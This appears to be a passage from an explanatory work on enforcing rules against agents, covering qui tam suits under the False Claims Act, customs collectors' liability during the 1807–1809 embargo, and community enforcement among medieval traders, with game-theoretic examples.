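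The merchants also had an interest in weaker enforcement, and their complaints alone would not show that bounties reduced compliance. Still, Parrillo's explanation suggests an effect that the informer example leaves out. The example fixes the officer's gain from neglect at 30, but an officer who feels hunted by informers may lose his pride in the roads and then have more to gain by neglecting them.

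### The False Claims Act

Congress still allows informers to bring some cases. The False Claims Act, passed during the Civil War and strengthened in 1986, lets a private person sue anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government out of money. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the informer a relator. A losing defendant pays three times the government's loss plus penalties. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025), the relator normally receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30% if it declines and the relator carries on alone.

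The Act suits frauds that cost each taxpayer very little and that only insiders can see. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 matters of its own. Settlements and judgments also reached a record, at almost $6.9 billion, of which more than $5.7 billion came from health care cases.

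Relators' suits accounted for $5.34 billion of that total. Relators received only about $330 million, or 6%, because several of the largest judgments were not final. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* lists a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Both companies have appealed, and no relator has yet received a share of either judgment. The record total therefore includes nearly $1.9 billion that the government may never collect.

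The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* list 18,253 relators' suits since October 1986, with settlements and judgments of about $61 billion. About $53 billion of that, or 87%, came from suits that the government took over or otherwise pursued. Relators' awards were about $10 billion, or 16% of the total. In 1987, relators filed 31 suits, while the government started 340 matters itself.

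These figures don't show how much fraud the Act prevents. More suits could mean more fraud, or more people willing to report it. Cases that the government joined may account for so much of the total because officials pick the strongest cases, or because their involvement makes the cases stronger. But the growth in suits suggests that the promise of a share brings out information that officials would otherwise have had to find themselves.

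The Act deals with several of these problems by combining the informer with a prosecutor. A relator files his suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate before the defendant learns of it. He cannot then drop the suit without the written consent of the court and the Attorney General, which makes it harder to sell his silence, though he can still do so before filing. Officials can also end a suit they think does more harm than good. Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, upheld the dismissal, over the relator's objection, of her claims about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had at first left her to pursue the case alone, but later stepped in and argued, among other things, that the case had no merit and conflicted with public health policy.

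This power limits over-enforcement, but it also lets officials protect a defendant they favour by ending a relator's case, even when he has uncovered a fraud. The relator is entitled to a hearing first.

### Whether the Constitution allows private accusers

Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several other companies under the Act in 2019. She alleged that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get larger payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case and became the first judge to hold the relator provisions unconstitutional. She reasoned that a relator exercises the powers of a federal officer, but no president, department head or court had appointed Zafirov.

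The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned that decision on 1 September 2026 in *United States v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, an officer must both exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position. The court relied only on the second requirement, as National Law Review's *Zafirov Update* explains. A relator's position is not continuing because his role ends with his case, he receives no regular pay, and no successor takes his place if he gives up. The court therefore did not decide how much executive authority he exercises.

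Appeals courts for four other regions had reached the same result, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*. But the ruling settles only the question of appointment. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the Act violates the clauses that give executive power to the President and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Those arguments are more relevant to the difference between the two methods of enforcement, because they concern how much control the President must have over the people who enforce federal law. He can dismiss a prosecutor but not a relator, although his officials can ask a court to end the relator's case.

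History is important to the dispute. Pfander notes that in the 1790s Congress, the courts and the President's officials all treated informers' suits against slave traders as an ordinary way to enforce the law, and he finds no constitutional objections from that time. Those who think the Act is invalid dispute how much weight early practice should carry.

Similar challenges are pending elsewhere, including in the Third Circuit, where Janssen is appealing. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* describes Supreme Court review as possible, though perhaps less likely while the appeals courts agree. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the relator provisions in a 2023 dissent. The Justice Department, which gains money and information from relators, has regularly defended the provisions in court. If the challengers won, insiders could still report fraud and be paid for it if Congress chose, but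 they would depend on officials to bring the case.

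## Orders against lawsuits: the American embargo of 1807–1809

During the embargo of 1807–1809, American customs collectors answered to both the President and the courts. The President could dismiss a collector for letting ships go, but a collector who detained them risked being sued and ruined by a jury's verdict.

Britain and France were at war, and each seized American ships that traded with the other. President Thomas Jefferson did not want to fight either country, so he proposed keeping American ships at home. This would save sailors and cargoes from capture and deprive both countries of American goods until they respected the rights of neutral traders. American exports were about $102 million a year in 1805–1807, according to figures in *The Cost of Being In-between* (Callaway, 2019). More than half were foreign goods that American merchants were re-exporting.

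Trade between American ports had to continue, because many towns depended on food that came by sea. But a ship carrying flour to Boston looked like one carrying flour to the West Indies until it was out of sight of land. The collector in each port decided whether a ship could leave, so he had to guess where it was really going.

### Five acts in little more than a year

The U.S. Congress passed the first embargo act on 22 December 1807. It forbade customs collectors to clear ships for foreign ports unless the President directed it. The owner of an ocean-going ship on a coastal voyage had to give a bond for twice the value of the ship and cargo. The act's only penalty was the loss of this bond if he did not land the cargo in an American port.

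The bond made an exception for "dangers of the seas", and nobody on land could tell whether a storm had driven a ship off course. One captain landed in Havana, blamed the weather, and said that the Spanish authorities would not let him leave without selling his cargo. The Supreme Court later ruled that he had not forfeited his bond. It was less willing to accept such an excuse for a ship bound from New York to Georgia that ended up at a Caribbean island, against the prevailing winds.

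*Reluctant Nationalists* (Mashaw 2007), a study of early federal administration, describes how merchants hurried to exchange their foreign-trade papers for coastal licences, which the first act did not cover. Congress closed this gap within three weeks with the act of 9 January 1808, which required coastal vessels to give bonds too (U.S. Congress, *Acts of the Tenth Congress of the United States*). A ship that broke the embargo was now forfeited along with its cargo, and if officers failed to seize them, the owner owed double their value. The captain and anyone else who knowingly took part faced a fine of $1,000 to $20,000. Officers received a share of the forfeitures, as they did under the ordinary customs laws.

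In March Congress extended the embargo to small boats and to exports by land. It also let the President authorise voyages to fetch American property stranded abroad, and 594 ships sailed with this permission. Many never came back, because their owners could make more by trading abroad than they lost on the bond.

The act of 25 April 1808 gave collectors the much broader power to detain any ship "ostensibly bound" for another American port whenever "in their opinions" the intention was to evade the embargo. They could hold the ship until the President decided the case. Collectors could therefore act on suspicion, without the proof of an offence that a court needed to order a forfeiture. This gave each collector something like a superior's discretion over every merchant in his port.

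The fifth act, of January 1809, was the harshest, and Congress passed it largely because of the trouble that collectors had with the fourth.

### Nearly two letters a day

Albert Gallatin, the Secretary of the Treasury, had to get collectors in dozens of ports to form similar opinions. In the first eleven months of the embargo, he sent out 584 circulars and letters of instruction about it, nearly two a day. His circular of 28 April listed grounds for suspicion, such as earlier evasions by the same people or an unusually large shipment of goods that the West Indies consumed. But the West Indies imported almost everything, so almost any cargo could look suspicious. He told collectors to "detain, investigate and refer" doubtful cases.

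Gallatin then tried to be more precise. On 6 May he told collectors that the President considered unusual shipments of flour, timber and similar goods sufficient reason to detain a ship. Two weeks later he allowed moderate shipments of provisions worth up to an eighth of the ship's bond, if nothing else was suspicious. It is much easier to check from Washington whether a collector has kept to a fraction than whether he has judged an owner's intentions well. But collectors still had to decide what counted as "unusual" or "moderate".

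Jefferson told Gallatin to count him as voting for detention whenever Gallatin was in doubt. He thought an officer on the spot could judge a ship better than someone reading papers in the capital. His instruction made central decisions more consistent but left most of the power with the collectors.

Under the law, only detentions went to Washington for a decision. If a collector cleared a suspicious ship, the case went no further. Merchants could petition the Treasury to remit a penalty, and some used their petitions to complain to Gallatin that an officer had been too severe. Lenient officers drew few complaints, because the owner of a ship that had slipped away to Jamaica had no reason to write. Gallatin partly made up for this by demanding weekly statements listing the ships that had loaded American produce and their destinations.

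Collectors held office at the President's will, so in principle he could dismiss the lenient ones. Mashaw finds signs of only an informal system for disciplining collectors. When a charge was serious enough, Gallatin asked for an explanation, as he did in November 1808 after a complaint of favouritism over permits in Boston. We therefore can't tell how much most collectors feared losing their posts. The embargo may also have made the posts less valuable, because many collectors lived partly on fees and commissions, which presumably fell with trade.

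### Why collectors feared juries

A shipowner who thought a collector had wrongly detained his ship could sue the collector personally, usually in a state court. A local jury then decided whether the collector had to pay. The collector had no immunity, even for an honest mistake about the law, unless a statute granted it.

Invented figures can illustrate how this affected collectors in different ports. Suppose a collector's post is worth $1,000 a year more to him than his next best occupation. If he values future income as the road officer does, losing the post costs him $9,000 in present value. If he clears a doubtful ship, the President has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out and dismissing him, an expected loss of $450. If he detains it, the owner may sue him for $4,000.

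In a port where people hate the embargo, the owner wins such a suit one time in five. Detaining the ship then costs the collector $800 on average, so he lets it go. To change the collector's mind, the President would have to raise the chance of dismissal to about one in eleven. In a port where people support the embargo, a collector under the same instructions detains the ship, because the owner wins only one time in fifty and detention costs the collector $80 on average. He has reason to detain even ships he thinks are probably innocent, since his superiors rarely overrule him.

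A jury that hated the embargo might award damages against a collector however carefully he had investigated before detaining a ship. He could then reduce his risk only by detaining fewer ships. Suits could in principle have made collectors more careful, but only where investigating first made them less likely to lose.

The collector's share of forfeitures did little to offset this risk. He received it only if a court condemned the ship, so he earned nothing by merely detaining one until the President decided. David Gelston, the collector of New York, made $37,000 from his share of seized property over eighteen years but lost $107,000 in a single lawsuit over a wrongful seizure. Yet a congressional report described him as someone who inquired, examined and reported, but made no seizure when he had any discretion in the matter.

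Six months into the embargo, Gallatin told Jefferson that collectors would not risk being sued, so the government would have to let the ships go and rely on the navy to stop them.

Some collectors detained ships anyway. The leading cases against officers come mostly from Massachusetts, where juries were especially hostile. But only officers who detained ships could be sued for it, so court records contain almost nothing about collectors who were too timid to do so.

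### Whether an order protected the man who obeyed it

In the spring of 1808, the owners of the *Resource* wanted to send her from Charleston to Baltimore with cotton and 140 barrels of rice. The collector believed she really was going to Baltimore. He admitted in court that he had refused to clear her only because of Gallatin's letter about provisions.

In *Gilchrist v. Collector of Charleston* (1808), William Johnson, a Supreme Court justice whom Jefferson had appointed, ordered the collector to clear the ship. Johnson reasoned that Congress had given the power to detain ships to the collector, who could use it only when he himself suspected an evasion. The President could review a detention afterwards, but he could not tell the collector beforehand what to think. Since this collector suspected nothing himself, he had no power to detain the ship, and a letter from the Treasury could not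 give him that power.

Jefferson asked his Attorney General, Caesar Rodney, for an opinion. Rodney argued that the court had no power to issue such an order, and that the owners should have sued the collector for damages instead. The collector would then have had to pay out of his own pocket for following the President's instruction. Johnson replied that a suit for damages would not have helped the owners much either. Their lost profit was hard to estimate, and collectors were judgment-proof against the biggest merchants, since no collector could have paid a very large sum.

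Jefferson had Rodney's opinion published and told the collectors to follow his instructions and disregard Johnson's ruling. By then the ship had long since sailed, according to *Rodney letter to Jefferson* (Oxford University Press, 2013).

Johnson suspected that the collector had not fought the case very hard because he wanted a judge to settle it. If the court upheld the instruction, it would be safer to obey, and if the court rejected it, he would have an excuse not to. Johnson also pointed out an easy way around his own ruling. If the collector had said that he himself suspected the ship, instead of admitting that he was following orders, the court would have had to refuse the owners' request.

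The Supreme Court dealt with similar questions after the embargo ended. In October 1808 a merchant named Bacon brought flour from Baltimore to Barnstable, Massachusetts, and got a permit to land it. An inspector seized the ship the next day. Bacon offered a bond of any amount for her release, but the deputy collector, William Otis, told him, "I have got your vessel and I will keep her." The officers landed part of the flour. Unknown people later took the ship and the rest of the cargo, which they sold in the West Indies.

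Bacon sued and won, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Otis's appeal in *Otis v. Bacon* (1813). The law allowed collectors to detain ships bound for another American port, but this one had already arrived. Otis had instructions from the Treasury, and the President had confirmed the detention, but neither could justify a detention that the law did not allow.

The officers did better in the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Crowell v. McFadon* in 1814. The schooner *Union* left Baltimore with 650 barrels of flour for Machias, near the Canadian border, and headwinds drove it into Hyannis, in the Barnstable district. Its papers still showed an earlier destination even closer to the border, so the collector, Joseph Otis, detained the ship, and the President approved. A Massachusetts jury awarded the flour's owner $3,716.30. The Supreme Court reversed because the law relied on the collector's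 opinion, and he could not be liable for acting on it honestly, even if he could not show that his suspicion was reasonable.

A year later, in *Otis v. Watkins*, the Court said that a collector was protected if his opinion was honest, even if it was hasty. Justice Brockholst Livingston wrote that otherwise no public officer would be "hardy enough" to act. Chief Justice John Marshall disagreed on this point because he thought a collector who had to report to the President ought to take reasonable care over the facts. Marshall's rule would have given collectors a reason to investigate, but also have let a hostile jury decide whether they had investigated enough.

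Under these rulings, a collector was fairly safe from shipowners' lawsuits if he honestly suspected a ship that was still on its way, but not if he merely did as the President told him. The more the law relied on the collector's own judgment, the better it protected him, but the less power it gave the President to direct him.

### What Gallatin asked for and what Congress gave him

By the summer of 1808, Gallatin thought the existing powers were too weak. The blog post *Congress must legalize all means . . . necessary to obtain it's ends* (elektratig, 2009) reproduces the main passage of his letter of 29 July to Jefferson. Gallatin wrote that if the embargo had to continue, no ship should move without the executive's permission. Collectors should be able to seize property anywhere and remove the rudders of ships in harbour, "without being liable to personal suits". He also wanted a small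 army along the Canadian border.

Gallatin called such powers "equally dangerous and odious" but saw no other way to enforce the policy. The historian Bradford Perkins suggests that Gallatin may have been trying to shock Jefferson into reconsidering it. Jefferson instead replied on 11 August that if the country preferred the embargo to war, Congress would have to legalise whatever means the embargo required.

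Congress granted much of this on 9 January 1809 in the fifth act, *An Act to enforce and make more effectual an act*, usually known as the Enforcement Act. Nobody could load a ship without a permit and a bond for six times the value of the ship and cargo. The collector could refuse the permit if he suspected evasion or if the President told him to. The President could use the army, navy and militia to enforce the embargo. Informers could receive half of some fines.

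The act also dealt with the problem in the *Gilchrist* case by binding collectors to obey the President's instructions and allowing them to use those instructions as a defence in court. A merchant could ask a federal judge, sitting without a jury, to release his goods, but if he lost he had to pay three times the collector's costs.

Congress rejected two of Gallatin's proposals for limiting lawsuits against collectors. One would have let only federal courts hear these suits, and the other would have spared a collector from damages if the Treasury ruled that his seizure was reasonable. Merchants could therefore still sue in a state court, where a local jury would decide whether the collector's instructions excused him. Levy's *Embargo Acts (1807–1809)* says that a compliant Congress gave Jefferson everything he requested, which is not quite right on lawsuits. The same Congress was, however,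 willing to let the President use soldiers for everyday law enforcement.

We can't tell how well the new defence would have worked, because Congress repealed the embargo less than two months later.

### What juries did to the prosecutions

Juries also decided many of the government's cases against people who broke the embargo. In the federal court in Massachusetts, juries convicted in 12 of these cases and acquitted in 53 during 1808 and 1809. John Quincy Adams, the future president, wrote that the court had once sat for seven or eight weeks and tried more than forty cases without a jury conviction.

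The judge in that court, John Davis, belonged to the party that opposed the embargo, but he had upheld it as constitutional in *United States v. The William* (1808). In cases to seize a ship or cargo for an offence at sea, he sat without a jury, and most of those cases ended in conviction. They differed from the jury cases in other ways, and some owners did not contest them, but it is hard to believe that the evidence in the jury cases was so much weaker.

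One lawyer kept telling juries that the embargo was unconstitutional, even after Davis threatened him with contempt of court. Since juries did not have to give reasons, nobody knows how many agreed with him and how many doubted the evidence.

At a conviction rate of 12 in 65, even the largest fine, $20,000, costs a defendant only about $3,700 on average, and the smallest costs less than $200. This assumes that the government catches and prosecutes every offender, which it did not. The fur merchant John Jacob Astor made $200,000 on one voyage during the embargo. (He had the President's permission for it, to take home a distinguished Chinese mandarin who turned out to be an ordinary man in fine clothes.)

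In places like Massachusetts, juries weakened both methods of enforcement. They acquitted merchants, which weakened the judicial penalties, and awarded damages against collectors, which made collectors less willing to follow orders. More instructions from Washington could not solve either problem.

### Did the courts protect citizens or wreck the policy?

One argument for the courts is how far Jefferson was willing to go. He suggested refusing permits to people from towns "tainted with a general spirit of disobedience" unless they could show they had never supported resistance. He also wanted to choose personally which convicted offenders should die as an example. A law that lets an official stop any ship on suspicion is easy to abuse, and a suit for damages was one of the few remedies a merchant had. Americans also remembered how the British Crown had used courts without juries to enforce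 its trade laws before the Revolution.

But the protection was slow and unreliable. The owner of the *Union*'s flour waited almost six years for a final decision and then got nothing. A court order to release a ship could help sooner. Johnson issued one in *Gilchrist*, and Mashaw notes that state courts issued some too, but Jefferson told collectors to ignore Johnson's ruling. Merchants in ports with friendly juries probably got more help from the collectors' fear of being sued than from any judgment.

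Gallatin's complaints support the opposite view, that lawsuits made it impossible to carry out a national policy. But Mashaw cites a 1982 article by the economist Jeffrey Frankel as evidence that the embargo cut foreign trade dramatically and hurt Britain more than the United States. The historian Leonard White concluded that most collectors did their duty and that the government had a system strong enough to enforce the embargo. He thought smuggling continued mainly because there were too few officers to watch hundreds of harbours and inlets.

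The fall in trade does not show that the collectors caused it. Some owners may have kept their ships in port because they respected the law, or because they feared the British and French navies. White's conclusion also covers only fifteen months, and Mashaw thinks it might have looked too optimistic if the embargo had lasted longer. Collectors would have seen more of their colleagues lose in court, and merchants would have learned that juries rarely convicted.

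Lawsuits probably made enforcement weaker and more uneven, but not impossible. Callaway attributes the embargo's end to domestic opposition and to falling government revenue, which came mainly from import duties. The Massachusetts legislature censured its own governor for helping to enforce the embargo. Neither Britain nor France had given way by the time it ended.

The government could have paid the damages itself whenever an officer had acted honestly, which would have compensated merchants without frightening the collectors. The President would then have needed to discipline careless collectors, since they would no longer have paid for their mistakes. Congress sometimes repaid officers who had lost in court, but a collector could not count on it. When Gelston asked for help, a committee lectured him on the rights of citizens. He had lost partly because a witness refused to testify, and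 his records had burned when the British set fire to Washington in 1814. He left office in 1820, and the government did not settle his accounts until 1842, after his death.

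## Agents who punish one another, and who disciplines the enforcers

During the American embargo, only officials, judges and jurors could punish a customs collector. But agents can also punish each other without holding any office, by refusing to deal or cooperate with an offender. This community enforcement requires neither a superior nor a court, so it is not one of Tocqueville's two methods.

### When shunning deters

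Imagine a group of traders who carry and sell each other's goods. Each trader's dealings with the others are worth 10 a year to him, and like the road officer he values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. One of them gets a single chance to keep 30 that belongs to another trader. Let s be the share of his later dealings that he loses for good if he takes the money. Losing all of them would cost him 10 × 9 = 90 in today's terms, so he stays honest if

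30 ≤ s × 90

which means that s must be at least one third. The others could instead shun him completely for a few years. Four years is enough, because he then loses about 31, but three years costs him only about 24.

This works only if the other traders hear about the theft, agree that it was an offence, and are willing to give up their own dealings with him. If 60% of them hear about it, 70% of those think it was an offence and 80% of those stop dealing with him, he loses 33.6% of his dealings, which is just enough to make the theft unprofitable. If only half of them hear about it, he loses 28% and the theft is still profitable. The group must also recognise him when he comes back, which is easier with a merchant whose family everyone knows than with an AI agent that can return under a new name.

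Shunning suits trade better than road repair. A trader whom the others shun no longer handles their goods, so he can't cheat them again, but a shunned road officer keeps his post and his roads. Suppose the other officers stop lending him carts and timber, a favour worth 10 a year. In today's terms, he loses 90 but saves 300 by neglecting his roads every year from now on. The favours would have to be worth at least 33.3 a year for their loss to deter him.

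The other officers also have little reason to shun him, since they do not use his roads and may be neglecting their own. A community enforces the rules its members care about, which may differ from the principal's. Farmers who benefit from low tax valuations would be more likely to shun an honest assessor than a careless one.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known example of community enforcement comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt would send goods to an agent in Tunisia or Sicily, who could run off with them, lie about the price or neglect the sale. Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the traders controlled their agents through what he called a coalition, in which merchants shared news about agents and refused to hire any agent who had cheated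 one of them. His evidence came from the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why it can be in a merchant's own interest not to hire an agent who has cheated other merchants but never him. Suppose that an agent can gain 30 by cheating and that his merchant always finds out. Every year there is also a one-in-four chance that they have to part for some other reason, such as bankruptcy. An agent with a good name then finds another merchant immediately, while a known cheat does not. A premium of 3.3 a year is enough to keep the agent with a good name honest, because he expects to earn it for ever. The known cheat needs 14.4 a year, because he expects to lose his post soon whatever he does. The merchant therefore saves about 11 a year by hiring the agent with the good name, even if he thinks the two men are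 equally honest by nature.

A merchant benefits from shunning a known cheat only if he expects other merchants to do the same. If merchants all expected one another to go on hiring cheats, a known cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent, and keeping him honest would cost no more.

The merchants also had an advantage over most principals, because many of them were agents themselves. Greif reports that 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly in the documents both sent goods through agents and acted as agents for others, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who had goods and was owed money around the Mediterranean had more to lose by cheating. When Ya'qub, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yahya of keeping the revenue from a sale, people who owed Yahya money refused to pay him.

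The case of Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, shows how severe the punishment could be. People accused him of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. He wrote to an associate who was ashamed to receive his letters, and complained elsewhere that "there is no one who will partner up in trading opportunities" with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concludes that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network of associates. Clearing his name did not end the matter as an acquittal in court would, because nobody could order the other traders to deal with him again.

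### The dispute over the Maghribi evidence

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In their view, the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents abroad. Some traders also formed a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie think the traders combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

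Much of the argument is about how to read a few letters. Edwards and Ogilvie take Abun's letter to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place, including an audience hall or a courtyard. He also says he never denied that the traders used courts. His question is whether a court could make a distant agent hand over the money. After appealing to the court several times without result, Ya'qub threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yahya's conduct. Yahya wanted the judge to clear his name so that other traders would pay him again.

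Greif also disagrees with Edwards and Ogilvie about the Maghribi traders' use of outsiders. A coalition should employ few outsiders, because an agent who does not expect other members to hire him has less to lose by cheating. Greif found that 2% of the agents in his sample were Muslim. In the documents that Edwards and Ogilvie cite against him, he counts between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa, non-Genoese agents handled at least 18% of the goods and money that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

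The comparison is imperfect because the first figure is a number of people and the second is a measure of value. The papers also come from a single synagogue, whose members may have written mostly to each other. Greif answers that legal documents from the same period record many dealings between people of different faiths, though hardly any in long-distance trade.

In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif claims that his critics have changed their position. He quotes them as saying in 2008 that the legal system was the traders' main method of enforcement, and in 2012 that the evidence is too thin to judge how much it mattered. Greif is not a neutral judge of this. But both sides now accept that a trader with a bad reputation could lose business with people he had never cheated, and they disagree mainly about how organised this was and how much the courts added. Abun's letters are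 good evidence that traders sometimes punished each other in this way, but we cannot tell from a handful of contested cases how many agents the threat kept honest.

### A private judge who keeps records

Merchants at a large fair may meet only once, and they cannot check a stranger's reputation by writing to everyone who has dealt with him. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled how a private judge could solve this problem at the fairs of Champagne, which drew merchants from across medieval Europe. The judge in their model hears complaints, awards damages, and keeps a record of anyone who has not paid, but he has no soldiers or bailiffs.

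In an example with invented numbers, an honest deal is worth 10 to each merchant, and each makes one deal a year. Before dealing, a merchant pays the judge 1 to find out whether his partner has unpaid damages on record, and he refuses to trade if so. Anyone who cheats gains 30, but the judge then orders him to pay 35. Nobody can force him to pay, but if he refuses, no one will trade with him again, and he loses 9 a year for ever, which is worth 81 today. He therefore pays the 35, and because that is more than the 30 he gained, he had no reason to cheat.

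Each merchant might prefer to save his fee and let others do the checking. In the model, however, a merchant can complain to the judge only if he consulted the judge before the deal. If he skipped the fee, his partner would know he had no remedy and would cheat him. The fees also pay for the records and give the judge something to lose. The judge could demand bribes by threatening to record false debts, but he stays honest if extortion would cost him more in future fees than it brings in.

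The judge and the merchants need each other, because he tells them whom to avoid and they carry out his sentence by doing so. Real judges at the fairs may have had force behind them, since the counts of Champagne ran courts there and appointed wardens. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, connect the rise of merchants' own law, and its later replacement by state courts, with changes in the costs and risks of long-distance trade. They find that communities and courts tend to suit different kinds of transaction, but that courts weaken community enforcement. Presumably a merchant has less to fear from being shunned by his community when a court protects his dealings with strangers.

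### When one breach spreads

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can sometimes enforce honesty even if nobody tells anyone else who has cheated. In his model, people meet at random and know only what has happened to them. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone he meets, his victims do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

Cheating can take a long time to spread through a large group. Suppose 200 traders meet in pairs once a year, and an honest deal is worth 10 to each of them. When one trader starts cheating, the number of cheats roughly doubles each year at first but is still only about 56 after six years, so he can keep exploiting honest partners throughout that time. If two cheats who meet gain nothing from each other, the threat that cheating will spread deters him only if cheating an honest partner brings him less than about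 9 on top of the usual 10. If all the other traders heard immediately and refused to deal with him, the threat of that refusal would deter him even if the extra gain were as high as 90.

The victims also have to be willing to cheat others in turn. A trader whose partner has cheated him may prefer to accept the loss and stay honest, because cheating others would hasten a collapse that hurts him too. Once cheating starts, even by mistake, it ruins everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong.

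### Agreeing on what counts as an offence

Traders may disagree about what counts as cheating, though the discussion so far has assumed they agree. For example, some may think an agent who sold damp cloth at a low price was dishonest, while others think he was sensible. Suppose the agent earns 10 a year, half from each of two merchants, and could gain 60 by cheating. If one merchant stops dealing with him, he loses 45 in future earnings, so cheating still pays. If both stop, he loses 90, so it doesn't. Neither merchant wants to give up a useful agent for nothing, so each will refuse to deal with him only if he expects the other to do the same.

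In 2012 Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argued that law can solve this problem even without a government to enforce it. In their model, an institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and private people carry out the punishment. A merchant who disagrees with some of the classifications still has a reason to follow them if they are close enough to his own views, because he can use them to predict when others will join in punishing someone. The classifications therefore have to be public, reasonably stable and predictable in new cases. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* criticises the many social scientists who equate law with a stable government able to enforce its rules.

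On this view, a court can be useful even if it never collects a fine. Greif similarly argues that the Maghribi courts helped define offences and made them public. When a Massachusetts court ruled against a road surveyor, his neighbours also learned that he had broken the law, and the disgrace may have worried him more than the fine.

### Who makes the enforcer punish

Enforcers are agents too, and someone has to watch them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives. Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could end with people who would punish wrongdoing without anyone making them. Without such people, those at the bottom of the chain have to discipline those at the top.

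*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models how this could happen. The group has k producers and one enforcer. Each producer chooses an amount x to contribute. He loses x, and every other member, including the enforcer, gains f(x). The enforcer can then spend y on punishing a producer, who loses g(y). Everyone can see what everyone else does.

A producer who contributes nothing saves x and suffers one punishment, so he contributes if

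x ≤ g(y)

The enforcer would rather not spend y. But if he lets an offender off, all the producers stop contributing for good. He therefore punishes if the effort costs him less than their future contributions are worth to him:

y ≤ k × f(x) × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is again the weight he gives next year relative to this year. After the punishment everybody goes back to contributing as before, and the offender faces no further consequences.

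Without an enforcer, the group can do no better than to stop all cooperation as soon as anyone fails to contribute. If each producer's work benefits k others, he then contributes if

x ≤ k × f(x) × δ

The factor 1/(1 − δ) is missing because a producer has to contribute every year to keep benefiting from the others' work. An enforcer has to punish only once to benefit every year afterwards. The more weight people give to the future, the greater the enforcer's advantage.

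Suppose a group has eleven members, f(x) is the square root of x, δ is 0.3, and each unit the enforcer spends on punishment takes one unit from the offender. The best contribution for the group would be 25, which either arrangement could support if the members were as patient as the road officer. With this lower δ, eleven producers with no enforcer contribute at most 9 each, and the group's total gain is 231 a year. If one member becomes the enforcer, the other ten contribute 18.4 each and the total gain rises to 245. The group is better off with an enforcer, even though it has one fewer producer and the enforcer does nothing as long as everyone contributes.

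If each unit the enforcer spends on punishment takes only half a unit from the offender, the ten producers contribute at most 12.2 each, and only if the group also withdraws cooperation from offenders for a time. The total gain is then 227, slightly less than the group would gain with no enforcer.

### Why a second punishment can weaken the first

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that an offender may fear punishment less when he faces both the enforcer and the group than when he faces the enforcer alone. The enforcer punishes only because he expects to keep benefiting from the producers' contributions, so if they respond to an offense by no longer contributing, he has no reason to punish.

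Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the others' contributions are worth 10 a year to the offender and 10 a year to the enforcer. Future contributions are worth 90 to the enforcer today, so he is willing to spend up to 90 on a punishment. If the offender loses 2 for each unit the enforcer spends, he loses 180. Now suppose the producers also withhold their contributions for one year after an offence. The offender loses another 9, but the enforcer has 9 less to look forward to and will spend only 81, which reduces the offender's loss from his punishment to 162. The offender loses 171 in total, less than from the enforcer's punishment alone. If the producers withheld their contributions for ever, the enforcer would have no reason to punish, and the offender would lose only 90.

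If each unit of the enforcer's effort takes only half a unit from the offender, the enforcer alone can make him lose 45. Adding a year without contributions raises his loss to 49.5. The group should add its own punishment when one more unit of the enforcer's effort would take less than one unit from the offender, and leave offenders to the enforcer when it would take more.

Punishing an offender several times for the same offence doesn't help. He would contribute less while the punishments continued, because he would suffer whether or not he contributed, and the enforcer would lose what he held back.

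A group that relies on enforcers is also less likely to collapse by accident. Suppose each of ten producers fails to contribute by mistake once in a hundred years. If any failure ends all cooperation, the group collapses about one year in ten. With an enforcer, it collapses only if he also fails to punish the mistake. If he fails to punish one mistake in a hundred, the group collapses about one year in a thousand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of Somalia in which small offences led to major feuds where the state was weak or absent.

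Most people in a large society see little of what others do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that punishment by an enforcer still works best if he is effective and better informed than the producers, for example because he belongs to a police force that shares information. Without that advantage, a group can sometimes do better by exploiting what the enforcer doesn't know, but in their example this raises the highest possible contribution only from 493.827 to 493.830.

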